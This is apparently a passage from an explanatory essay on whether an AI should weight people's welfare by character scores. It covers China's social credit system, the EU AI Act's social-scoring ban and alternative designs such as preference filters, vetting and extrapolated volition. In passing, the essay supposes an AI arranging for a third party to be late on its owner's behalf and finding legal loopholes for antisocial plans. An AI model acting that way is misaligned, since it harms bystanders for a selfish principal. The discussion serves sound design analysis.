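Other tools protect the records instead of hiding the result. A phone could calculate its owner's score from messages and recordings that never leave it, and send the AI only the weight. With homomorphic encryption, a central computer could do the calculation on encrypted data without reading it. Either method would make it much harder for hackers, employees or a future government to obtain everyone's private conversations.

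Neither would stop the monitoring. The phone would still be listening, and its owner would still get less medical care if the score was low. The weight itself can also reveal private information. If the weight on a woman's welfare fell the day after a family dinner, anyone who saw the change could guess that something had happened there. People would also have a strong reason to tamper with their phones, so the designer would need phones that their owners could not control.

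Encryption also might not make people feel free to speak. Karpa told another group in the Kazakh survey that encryption kept their answers confidential, and this had no detectable effect on how many sensitive questions they answered. One written assurance in an autocracy is a limited test, and some participants may not have believed it. But the encryption protected participants from the people who might punish them, whereas on-device scoring would not protect people if the punishment came from the score itself.

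## What happened where governments scored trustworthiness, and what does the law now forbid?

China's social credit system is the best-known attempt by a government to record who can be trusted. It consists of many separate records, blacklists and "redlists" (lists of people and firms that get better treatment), which courts, ministries and cities keep for their own purposes. Most of them concern businesses, and some concern officials and public bodies. There is no single national score for every citizen, although many people outside China believe there is one, and that it falls when people play too many video games and decides whether they can travel or find work.

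China's social credit system began as an attempt to introduce credit reports in a country where many people had no financial records. The government formally announced it in 2002 and soon extended it beyond loan repayment to compliance with regulations, such as those on food safety. In 2014 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan for the years to 2020 that called for rewards and punishments covering the whole of society. The plan left much of the detail to ministries and cities, which is partly why their efforts never formed a unified system.

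Ordinary credit reports remain separate. The central bank keeps them, and by 2019 it had basic records on 990 million people. The reports cover only finance and have no blacklist attached.

### The list of court defaulters

The Supreme People's Court runs the blacklist that restricts individuals most. It names "judgment defaulters", people who could obey a court judgment, usually an order to pay money, but don't. The Court started the list in 2013, after finding that defendants had evaded or resisted enforcement in over 70% of the cases concluded between 2008 and 2012 in which the defendant had property.

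Judges can list people for refusing to pay when able, hiding assets, faking evidence, threatening officials, breaking a spending ban or abandoning a settlement without good reason. They can't list children or anyone whose seized property already covers the debt.

Anyone can look up a defaulter online. Some courts have also shown defaulters' names in cinemas or played a warning to people who phone them. People on the list may not fly, take high-speed trains, stay in starred hotels, buy property or go on holiday, on the reasoning that they should pay what they owe before spending money on luxuries. They also can't become company directors, and they can't send their children to expensive private schools, which penalises children who owe nothing.

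A listing normally lasts two years, and violence or repeated offences can add one to three years. Once the debtor pays the debt, the court must delete the entry within three working days.

The list is much narrower than a character score, since people are listed for refusing to pay their debts, whether they are kind or cruel. But judges sometimes have to assess sincerity. Human Rights Watch reported the case of Li Xiaolin, a lawyer who wrote an apology after a defamation suit. The court decided the apology was insincere and blacklisted him without telling him. He found out in 2016 when he tried to buy a plane ticket home.

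By July 2018 the list had 4.4 million people on it. The Court reported 12.2 million restrictions on buying air tickets, which presumably counts blocked purchases, since it is nearly three times the number of people listed. It also reported that 2.8 million defaulters had met their obligations under pressure from the list. Some of them would have paid anyway, and the Court didn't compare them with similar debtors who were not listed. Still, a travel ban that ends on payment is a strong reason to pay, so the list probably does recover some debts, though that doesn't mean it makes anyone more honest.

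### Points in Rongcheng

Several dozen cities came closer to scoring character. Rongcheng, on the coast of Shandong province, gave each adult resident 1,000 points to start with and added or deducted points according to a published catalogue. The total put each resident in a grade, from AAA down to D. These are some of the city's early rules, which it has since overhauled:

| Conduct | Change in points |
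|---|---|
| Getting a traffic ticket | −5 |
| Spreading "harmful information" online | −50 |
| Winning a national sports or cultural competition | +40 |
| Earning a city-level award, for example for a heroic act | +30 |

Residents in the top grade could rent public bicycles without a deposit, and they got cheaper winter heating and better terms on bank loans. Drunk driving put a resident straight into grade C.

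Unlike a secret algorithm, a published catalogue let residents know what would lose them points, and some cities let people appeal. But the catalogue shows how easily a government can write its own interests into a definition of trustworthiness. One resident lost 950 points in three weeks for repeatedly circulating letters online about a medical dispute, the same penalty as for 190 traffic tickets at 5 points each. An athlete could gain more points for a medal than someone else could for a heroic act.

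The central government disapproved of such schemes. In July 2019 a spokesperson for the National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency that helps run social credit, announced that cities could use personal scores to reward people but not to punish them. Some cities then switched to rewards only, and others never launched their schemes.

### Zhima Credit

Foreign reports have often confused the government's system with Zhima Credit (also called Sesame Credit), a private scheme run by Ant Group, the finance affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba. It began in 2015, when the central bank let eight companies try out credit reports for people with little or no borrowing history. Joining was voluntary, and scores ran from 350 to 950. Ant kept the formula secret, but it drew on people's purchases, their payments, whether they turned up for travel bookings and what their friends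 were like. People with high scores could get loans from Ant more easily, or book a hotel room or rent a bicycle without a deposit.

Zhima never scored anyone on playing video games. That story comes from an interview in which an Alibaba director suggested that heavy players might count as less trustworthy. Zhima did deduct points from people on the courts' list of defaulters, so it wasn't entirely separate from the state.

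Zhima's data also showed no statistically significant link between what it measured and whether people repaid their loans, even though Ant had data on more than 300 million users and repayment is much easier to check than goodness. The central bank did not extend the eight companies' licences, and Zhima became a loyalty programme for users of Alibaba's services.

### What people in China think of it

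The political scientist Genia Kostka surveyed 2,209 internet users in China in 2018. About 80% approved of social credit systems, 19% were neutral and 1% disapproved. More than 80% of respondents used a commercial scheme such as Zhima, while 7% knew that they belonged to one run by a local government. Many may therefore have been approving of a commercial app that spared them from paying deposits. People may also hesitate to criticise the government in a survey, as Karpa's experiment in Kazakhstan suggests.

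Kostka and two colleagues later ran an experiment with about 750 Chinese students. Telling them that the government could use social credit for repression lowered their support, while telling them that the system helps keep social order did not raise it. Approval in the first survey was therefore high partly because people had not heard about the system's repressive potential.

It is much harder to find good evidence that any of these schemes made people more trustworthy. Rongcheng rewarded residents for the good deeds it counted, so a rise in the count could reflect the reward, better record-keeping or a real change in people.

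### Credit repair

China's recent reforms are mostly meant to stop officials from inventing penalties and to make records easier to clear. Since 2021, a national catalogue has set out what public bodies may record as social credit information, and a second list has set out which penalties they may attach to it. In March 2025, the central offices of the Communist Party and the State Council issued 23 guidelines that extend the system across government, business and individuals and require a legal basis for punishment.

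Clearing a bad entry is called credit repair. A State Council plan from 2025 sorts entries into three levels:

| Entry | How long it stays public |
|---|---|
| Minor | In principle, officials do not publish it |
| General | 3 months to 1 year |
| Serious | 1 to 3 years |

To have an entry removed early, a person or firm must correct the problem, wait for the minimum period and apply. The planning agency's revised repair rules for 2026 follow the same process. Under a one-off measure the central bank announced for its separate credit reports, lenders no longer see an entry for a debt of up to 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) if the borrower fell behind between 2020 and 2025 and repaid it in full by the end of March 2026.

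These rules avoid some of the difficulties of scoring whether someone has reformed, because an official can check whether he has paid a fine without deciding whether he is sorry. They also limit how long one mistake can count against a person. But they leave the lists in place, and someone wrongly listed may lose a job or miss a funeral before the error is corrected.

### European governments

Democratic governments have also scored people's trustworthiness, usually to catch fraud. The Dutch tax administration kept a register called FSV, which combined suspicions from its own files, other public bodies and third parties. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a legal analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, reports that the Dutch data protection authority found the register unlawful because it lacked a legal basis and a sufficiently defined purpose. Automated risk profiling also contributed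 to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials took disproportionate measures against families they suspected of fraud. In 2020 a Dutch court ruled against another risk-scoring system, SyRI.

The European Commission gives a very similar case as an example of what the law now forbids. A tax authority uses AI to sort parents into categories such as "deliberate intent/gross negligence", based partly on low income and dual nationality, which don't show what a parent intended. The authority then stops their benefits, demands repayment and denies them the usual arrangements for paying off debts.

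Poland dropped a programme that profiled unemployed people after it was found unconstitutional. Dutch and Polish officials were trying to assess only whether people qualified for particular benefits, not their overall goodness, and they still faced serious legal problems.

### The EU's ban, element by element

The European Union's AI Act, a law that regulates AI according to its risks, bans a few uses outright. Article 5(1)(c) covers what is usually called social scoring, though the term does not mean every scoring of people. The ban applies only if all of the following are true:

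- Someone sells an AI system, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system evaluates or classifies people over a certain period of time.
- It does so on the basis of their social behaviour, or of personal or personality characteristics that are known, inferred or predicted.
- The resulting score leads to worse treatment of some people, and that treatment either takes place in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or is unjustified or disproportionate to their behaviour.

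The Commission approved guidelines on how to read these words in February 2025. According to the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2025), they were to apply only after formal adoption in all the EU's languages. They are not binding, as the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) explains, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say. Until the Court rules on a case, the guidelines are the best indication of how regulators will read the ban.

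The first condition covers both companies and governments, but it requires an AI system. A clerk who deducts points by hand, following a printed catalogue, isn't using one, so a simple version of Rongcheng's scheme might escape this ban, although it could still break data protection law.

The phrase "over a certain period of time" excludes a single rating based on one specific situation. The European Commission warns against using this as a loophole. In its example, a refugee camp has cameras and motion sensors, and the condition would be met if officials analysed the recordings over time to judge whether a particular migrant might run away.

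Social behaviour includes volunteering, paying debts, obeying traffic rules and private conduct. Personality characteristics can include an AI's judgements about someone. The score can be a number from 0 to 1, a ranking or a label.

The ban can apply even without provable harm if a score leads to someone being treated less favourably than others, for instance by being singled out for extra inspections. The AI doesn't have to make the decision alone, as long as its output plays a sufficiently important part. A bank can't avoid the ban by buying the score from another company.

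The alternatives in the last condition cover different abuses. An insurer that prices life insurance using unrelated spending data from a bank uses information in the wrong context. A city that withdraws benefits from residents for returning library books late or volunteering too little punishes them out of proportion to what they did. The second example resembles what many people imagine China's system to be.

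If a regulator investigates, the company or public body must show that its scoring is legitimate. It must explain where the data came from, and show that the data relate to the context where it uses the score and that any worse treatment is justified.

### Penalties and enforcement

The ban on social scoring has applied since 2 February 2025. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, gives the maximum fine for breaking the newest bans in Article 5 as €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to social scoring, so a company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €140 million.

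Nobody seems to have been fined under the ban on social scoring yet. Regulators have been able to enforce it since August 2025, but FPF found no announced action, and no case appears to have become public since. This could mean that companies are obeying the ban, that it covers very little of what they do, or that regulators are still getting started.

Enforcement has become somewhat easier to organise. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that from August 2026 the Commission's AI Office handles AI systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, as well as systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities handle most others. People can also report suspected violations through a new complaints tool. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed other parts of the Act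 but, according to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, did not roll back anything already in force.

### Would a character-sensitive objective be illegal?

Suppose a company sells an AI that helps European hospitals, landlords and employers make decisions, and the AI weights each person's welfare by a character score. This plainly meets most of the conditions of the legal ban. The AI infers the score from social behaviour, and it has to use observations over a period of time because a single one would be mostly noise.

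Giving extra weight to good people has the same practical effect as giving less weight to everybody else, although the company might argue that it treats nobody worse. Weights of 2 for a kind person and 1 for everybody else produce exactly the same choices as weights of 1 and 0.5. If there is one dose of painkiller, giving it to Amos because of his score means that Boris goes without. The European Commission notes that the ban may cover rewards for some people because they imply less favourable treatment of others.

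A better defence is that no data are unrelated to the company's purpose, because every act of kindness or cruelty is relevant to whether someone is a good person. The guidelines partly support this, since under them it matters whether the data have an apparent connection to the purpose of the evaluation. But the Act's own wording concerns whether the context in which the data arose is related to the context in which people are treated worse. If a man's quarrels with his sister lower his priority for a flat, those contexts have little to do with each other. The Act also leaves room for lawful evaluations with a specific purpose, but deciding how much a person matters in every decision is a very general one.

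The company could instead argue that bad people deserve less, so treating them worse is justified and proportionate. A court might consider this argument in the case of a torturer, but it would be less likely to accept it for ordinary selfishness or for someone the AI had merely predicted to be cruel. Even if the court fully accepted the argument, the company would still be in violation, because treating people worse in an unrelated context is enough on its own.

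So an AI that used one character weight for everything would very probably fall under the ban, although no court has considered such a case. It is less clear whether the ban covers a system that never calculates an explicit score, such as a neural network that has learned from people's judgements to favour those who seem kind. The Commission interprets "score" broadly enough to include labels and rankings, but a regulator would still have to show that the system was evaluating people's behaviour and that this caused it to treat some of them worse. Testing the system on pairs of applicants who differed only in their past kindness might provide the evidence.

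The Act also does not cover AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, or systems built solely for scientific research, so researchers could study character scores with volunteers. A government outside the EU could use such scores on its own residents unless its own laws forbade it.

Data protection law would also apply. FPF describes two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice on credit scores. In a case about the German company SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision, which is subject to strict limits, if someone else relies heavily on the score. In a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, it held that people have a right to meaningful information about the procedures and principles behind an automated decision. A designer would therefore have trouble keeping the scoring rule secret in the EU to prevent gaming.

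### Scoring that remains lawful

The ban leaves a lot of scoring alone, provided that it has a specific, legitimate purpose and complies with other laws. The European Commission gives these examples:

| Use | Why the ban does not apply |
|---|---|
| A lender scores customers on their income, spending and debts | The data are relevant to whether they can repay |
| An insurer charges a driver more after a device in the car records speeding | The data concern driving, and the increase matches the added risk |
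| An online shop gives faster refunds to customers who rarely return goods | Other customers keep the standard process |
| Passengers rate a driver | The rating only combines people's opinions of a service |

A small change could make each of these unlawful. The lender is not allowed to use a customer's unrelated personal characteristics, and the drivers' ratings could fall under the ban if an AI combined them with other information to judge the drivers as people.

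Some of the Commission's distinctions are hard to follow. The ban may cover monitoring refugees to predict whether they will run away, yet officials can use records of how well refugees followed camp rules to decide on their resettlement, as long as they follow migration law and the treatment is proportionate. One could reasonably question whether obeying camp rules has much to do with where a family should live. If regulators interpret "related" that broadly in other cases, the ban would prevent much less than its wording suggests.

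Police may combine data on people's behaviour from several contexts when it is relevant to preventing or prosecuting crime, but a separate ban stops them from using only a profile or personality assessment to predict that someone will offend. Many lawful uses, including credit scoring, count as high-risk under the Act and will have to meet extra requirements, such as human oversight. The Brussels Times reports that these requirements have been postponed to December 2027.

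A much narrower version of the character-sensitive objective might also be lawful. In Kagan's example of the factory explosion, the evidence of Boris's negligence comes from the same event as the injuries, so nobody has to score him over time. An AI that gave the painkiller to Amos because Boris was negligent would probably not be doing social scoring, though medical law might well require it to ignore who was at fault.

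## Can an objective guard against bad actors without scoring everyone?

Suppose an AI has one dose of painkiller for two strangers in equal pain, and gives it to the one with the higher character score. How much better is the recipient's character likely to be than if the AI had tossed a coin?

If character follows a bell curve, the better of two people picked at random is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean (the exact figure is 1/√π). The AI can only act on its best estimates, which vary less than character itself does. Their standard deviation is √reliability times that of character, so

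average character of the recipient = 0.56 × √reliability

The table uses the reliabilities implied by Hartshorne and May's tests of schoolchildren.

| Observations per person | Reliability | Recipient's character (standard deviations above the mean) |
|---|---|---|
| None (coin toss) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | .20 | 0.25 |
| 5 | .56 | 0.42 |
| 36 | .90 | 0.54 |
| Perfect knowledge | 1 | 0.56 |

Five observations give three quarters of the possible gain, so most of the gain from character weights doesn't require constant monitoring. But the possible gain is small. If a person one standard deviation above the mean has a weight of 1.2, a person one below has a weight of 0.8, and the dose is worth 10 units of welfare, then choosing the recipient by coin toss adds 10 to the weighted sum on average. Choosing after one observation of each stranger adds 10.5, and choosing with perfect knowledge adds 11.1.

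Pain usually differs between people too. If the benefit of the dose varies with a standard deviation of 3 units, giving it to whoever would benefit more adds 11.7, without any information about character. One observation of each person would raise this to about 11.8, and perfect knowledge of character to about 12.0. A designer who can collect only limited information should therefore ask people how much pain they are in.

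These figures assume that the scores are unbiased and that nobody games them. If only half of the steady differences between scores reflect goodness, as in the earlier example of counting donations, the gain from 36 observations falls from 0.54 to 0.38.

Unreliable scores also justify only small differences in weight. The best estimate of someone's character is

mean + reliability × (score − mean)

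and, as with the test for cruelty, the AI should use each person's expected weight. Take a man whose record puts him two standard deviations below the mean. At face value his weight would be 0.6. With a reliability of .90 it should be 0.64, with .56 it should be 0.78, and with .20 it should be 0.92. As the evidence gets weaker, everyone's weight approaches 1.

Other designs try to stop bad people from doing harm, or from profiting by it, with less information about each person.

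| Design | What the AI must know about a person | Whom it must examine | What a mistake costs that person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character weights | How good they are overall | Everyone | Some weight in every decision |
| Preference filter | Whether a particular want is a wish to harm | Anyone whose wants it serves | That want |
| Limits on harmful acts | Nothing about their character | Nobody | The help that the AI refuses |
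| Vetting | Whether they would misuse one tool | Applicants | Access to that tool |
| Proven wrongs | Whether a tribunal ruled against them | The accused | Some weight, until the ruling lapses or an appeal succeeds |
| Extrapolated volition | What they would want if they knew more | Everyone | Some of what they really want |

### Ignoring the wish to harm

The economist John Harsanyi defended a form of utilitarianism that counts people's preferences, but in 1977 he argued that it should exclude preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He reasoned that goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help that person hurt another out of spite. In his view, a malicious person remains a full member of the moral community except for the hostile part of his personality.

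The computer scientist Stuart Russell takes up this idea in his book *Human Compatible* (2019), which proposes that machines should learn what people want and help them get it. Suppose Alice cares about her own welfare, u₁, and also about Bob's, u₂. Let k₁ be how much she cares about his and k₂ how much he cares about hers. Adding up what both of them want gives

(u₁ + k₁u₂) + (u₂ + k₂u₁) = (1 + k₂)u₁ + (1 + k₁)u₂

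If Alice hates Bob and k₁ is −0.5, her malice halves the weight of his welfare in the AI's objective. If three people hate him this much, his weight falls to −0.5, and the AI gains by hurting him. Russell's remedy is to treat negative concern for others as zero, which restores Bob's weight to 1.

That still leaves popular people with extra weight. If a man has ten friends who each give his welfare a weight of 0.1, his total weight is 2, compared with 1 for a man with no friends. A stricter filter would also ignore good wishes for others and count only what people want for themselves. This gives the plain sum again, and the AI no longer needs data on who likes whom.

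The filter also prevents the total from favouring torture when there are enough torturers. If 100 torturers would each gain 1 unit from a spectacle in which the victim loses 50, the plain sum is +50. The filter excludes the torturers' gains, so the total is −50.

To apply it, the AI must still infer why somebody wants something. A landlord who evicts a tenant may need the flat or may hate the tenant. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* says the typical sign of antisocial preferences is a willingness to pay to make others worse off, and distinguishes this from punishing people who break social norms. Economists can separate the two in laboratory games where players burn each other's money, but outside the laboratory people's motives are mixed. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, which is mainly about preventing spite in AI systems, notes that nearly everybody wants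 to punish some wrongs, and that people seem not to think about deterrence when they take revenge. A victim who wants her attacker in prison might want other women to be safe, or want him to suffer, or both.

An AI can also see spite where there is none. The Center on Long-Term Risk mentions that negotiators often overestimate how much one side's gain must come at the other's expense. An AI that learned from their behaviour could conclude that they enjoy the other side's losses. Competitiveness can look like spite too. If Alice wants to be better off than Bob, her preferences are u₁ + e(u₁ − u₂), where e is how much she cares about being ahead. Bob's welfare, u₂, again has a negative sign, even though she may only want to beat him at tennis. Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* lists "the preferences of evil individuals" and preferences about relative position as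 separate open problems.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to these inferences as much as to inferences about character, but a mistake does less damage. If the AI wrongly concludes that the landlord is acting out of spite, it won't help with the eviction, but it will still help him if he has a heart attack.

The filter does not remove the need for personal data either. In *Human-Compatible AI*, Gardels quotes Russell's suggestion that machines could learn a separate preference model for each of the billions of people on Earth. Russell thinks this is realistic because Facebook already keeps more than two billion profiles, but that comparison may not reassure a designer who dislikes surveillance.

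### Limits on what the AI may do

A preference filter misses people who do harm without wishing anyone harm. A factory owner who poisons a river to save money may have nothing against the people downstream. If he gains 100 units of welfare and they lose 50, an AI that weights everyone equally and filters preferences would still help him. A designer can prevent this by forbidding certain acts, such as poisoning people, even when they would raise total welfare. The AI then maximises the unweighted sum of welfare by choosing among the remaining acts. It has to predict what an act will do, but it doesn't need to know whether the person asking for it is good.

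Russell accepts limits of this kind. He told Gardels that a person's right to life outweighs a religious belief that requires killing them, however deeply held.

Limits on an AI's actions are weaker when each AI works for one owner. In his summary of Russell's *Human Compatible* for the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin gives the example of Harriet, who is running late for a meeting with Ivan, and whose AI might arrange for Ivan to be even later. An AI working for somebody who cares about others would not consider this, so selfish owners get more out of their AIs. Laws could forbid antisocial plans, but a very capable AI might find loopholes, such as legal ways to jump a queue. Rohin is less worried about this than Russell, because if everyone had such an AI, people might also get better at noticing and penalising bad manners.

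An AI that maximised everybody's welfare equally might leave its owner and go to help people in Somalia, and nobody would buy one. Character weights wouldn't solve this, because many kind people in Somalia need help more than the owner does.

An AI could also need less information about people if it didn't try to learn what each of them wants. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes an AI of this kind, which increases people's power to pursue a wide range of possible goals, added up across people and over time. Torture would presumably score badly because it leaves the victim able to do very little. But a cruel person with more power can do more harm, and an AI that ignores people's goals may be slow to anticipate it.

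### Vetting people for dangerous tools

Even the plain sum gives an AI some reason to care who it is helping. If it hands a man a weapon and he shoots somebody, the victim's loss is part of the total. Let p be the chance that he misuses what the AI gives him, B the benefit if he uses it honestly, and H the harm if he doesn't. Giving it to him increases expected welfare if

(1 − p)B > pH

With a painkiller, H is close to zero, so nearly everyone should get it and the AI doesn't need to investigate anybody. With a tool for breaking into computer networks, H might be 1,000 times B, so the AI should refuse anyone whose chance of misusing the tool is above about 0.1%.

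AI developers can guard against bad actors by vetting people who want access to powerful tools. In 2026, developers ran access programmes that reserved their most advanced cyber tools for approved users, such as professional network defenders. A programme like this can check an applicant's identity, employer and permission to test particular systems without assessing their general moral character.

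Suppose 100 of 10,000 applicants are attackers. That 1% risk is ten times too high to give everyone access. If a check passes 95% of honest applicants and 5% of attackers, 9,405 honest people and 5 attackers get through, and the risk falls to about 0.05%. The check also refuses 495 honest people and 95 attackers, so 84% of the people it refuses are innocent. The same base-rate problem ruins tests for cruelty, but here innocent people lose access to only one tool, they can reapply with better evidence, and their welfare still counts fully in every other decision.

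Vetting is unfair in its own way, because a security researcher at a large company can prove who she is more easily than an equally honest one who works alone. An attacker can also steal an approved user's password, so the developer still has to watch how people use the tool.

### Counting only proven wrongs

None of these designs would give Amos the painkiller on the ground that Boris caused the explosion. A designer who thinks fault should matter could set each person's weight at 1 and reduce it only if a court or tribunal finds that the person committed a serious wrong. The accused would get notice, a chance to respond and a right of appeal, and any reduction would end after a fixed time.

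Like the earlier idea of counting only serious convictions, this needs no new monitoring, but it makes little difference to the total. If 1% of people have a reduced weight at any time, only about 2 in 100 random pairs of strangers include exactly one of them. In the other 98, the AI makes the same choice it would make using the plain sum.

The rule would still miss undetected torturers and repeat any bias in who gets prosecuted. It would also punish people twice. A man sentenced to five years in prison could also get lower priority for cancer treatment, a penalty no judge imposed. Where the wrong is theft, as with Feldman's Haves and Have Nots, a court can order the thieves to return the goods, which repairs much of the injustice without making anybody's pain count for less.

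### What people would want if they knew more

All the designs so far treat people's bad wishes as fixed and are meant to limit their effect. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) hopes that many bad wishes would disappear if people understood more. He proposes an AI that would do what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. The AI would act on those wishes to the extent that they agreed.

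In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so Fred really wants box B. Harsanyi made a similar distinction between people's actual and informed preferences. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, he describes a man with pneumonia who asks for an ineffective drug and would choose another if he knew the medical facts.

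Knowing the facts isn't enough to remove malice, since a sadist may know exactly how much his victim suffers. Yudkowsky therefore also takes into account people's wish to be better. In another example, Fred has decided to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. The AI examines Fred's mind and finds that he actually wants to kill Steve out of hatred, that he believes hatred is never a good reason to kill, and that he would be horrified by his plan if he felt less hatred. Yudkowsky would not count the killing as something Fred wants, but would not lower Fred's weight.

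This proposal would not avoid surveillance. Yudkowsky says that the AI's knowledge of a person might include "a complete readout of your brain-state", or at least an approximate model of their mind. Either would be more intrusive than anything a character score would need. According to Arbital, the proposal is also far too difficult for a first attempt at a powerful AI.

It isn't certain that long reflection would remove cruelty, either. *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* argues that dictators do terrible things mostly to stay in power, and that with unlimited security and wisdom even Putin would probably want a world full of flourishing people. Some replies object that people can enjoy terrorising others for its own sake, and that a zealot might want sinners to burn in hell even after losing his belief in God. Neither side has any data, because nobody has ever reflected for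 long enough to test this.

Yudkowsky argues that people who think everyone else is rotten are relying on an idea of something better. That idea also comes from a human mind, so the AI can find it there. This shows that people have better ideals, but not that those ideals would prevail.

A few people with cruel wishes could matter a great deal, depending on how the AI combines everyone's wishes. Arbital credits Thomas Cederborg with finding a flaw in one method, in which representatives of different people bargain and a randomly chosen one becomes dictator if they fail to agree. Suppose that 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. For the other 99%, failing to agree is worth

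0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

The other 99% would be better off letting the 1% have the whole future in return for a promise not to create hell. Giving everyone an equal voice therefore doesn't protect against bad actors if people can profit from threats.

Arbital suggests a fallback in case most people are selfish even after reflection. The extrapolated selves of the people who contributed to building the AI could reject the first result. The AI would then repeat the process without the parts of people that would not care about anyone else's welfare if given unchecked power. This resembles Harsanyi's exclusion of the hostile part of a personality, but it is also a kind of character test applied to everyone.

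### Don't people judge character already?

A defender of character weights can point out that people already treat each other according to character. Judges consider remorse and previous convictions, employers ask for references, and people stop inviting a cruel man to dinner. In models of indirect reciprocity, cooperation depends on such judgements. If AI systems took over much of the work of finding people homes, jobs and loans, and helped bullies as readily as anyone else, bullies would face fewer consequences than they do today.

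Equal weights can also reward bad character in ways that a preference filter misses. Suppose a husband flies into a rage whenever he doesn't get his way. He loses 10 units of welfare if the couple spend Christmas with his wife's mother, while his wife, who is patient, loses only 6 if they don't. Maximizing the unweighted sum means he gets his way every year. The filter doesn't help, because he has no wish to hurt her. A defender of weighting by character would add that courts and employers also make mistakes, yet nobody concludes that they should ignore character altogether.

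The Christmas example is a good objection to a simplistic use of the plain sum. But an AI that took later effects into account could have the couple take turns, because giving in encourages more rages. It could do this without judging the husband's general character or making his illnesses count for less.

The comparison with courts, employers and friends is weaker than it looks, partly because of scale. If each employer wrongly rejects an honest applicant 30% of the time, the chance that ten employers all reject her is about six in a million when they judge her independently, but 30% when they all use the same score. Mistakes by friends and employers are tolerable because someone else may judge differently, and an AI with one weight per person removes that protection.

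The purposes also differ. An employer wants to know whether a cashier will steal from the till, and a friend decides how to spend her own evenings, but neither decides how much somebody's pain matters. Courts come closest because they can take away a person's freedom, yet prisoners are still entitled to medical care. An AI that allocates painkillers has a job more like a doctor's than a friend's.

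Courts also let defendants know the charge, see the evidence and appeal. To contest a low character score, someone might have to dispute 36 small acts from six parts of her life and explain her motives for each, even though she has forgotten many of them. If 1% of people in a country of 60 million appealed each year, there would be 600,000 cases annually. Publishing enough of the scoring rule to make appeals meaningful would also make the score easier to game.

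The defender could accept all this and add safeguards: separate judgements for separate purposes, evidence about particular acts, notice, appeals and time limits. These would make the scheme much fairer, but they would also turn it into vetting or a system based on proven wrongs. What courts and employers do is a good argument for those two designs.

The safeguards can't settle whether a cruel man's toothache matters less than a kind man's. Someone who believes in adjusting welfare for desert will say that it does, and better measurement won't change the mind of anyone who disagrees. But the worry that bullying would have too few consequences doesn't depend on the answer, because people can still exclude a bully from their social lives while the AI helps him find a dentist.
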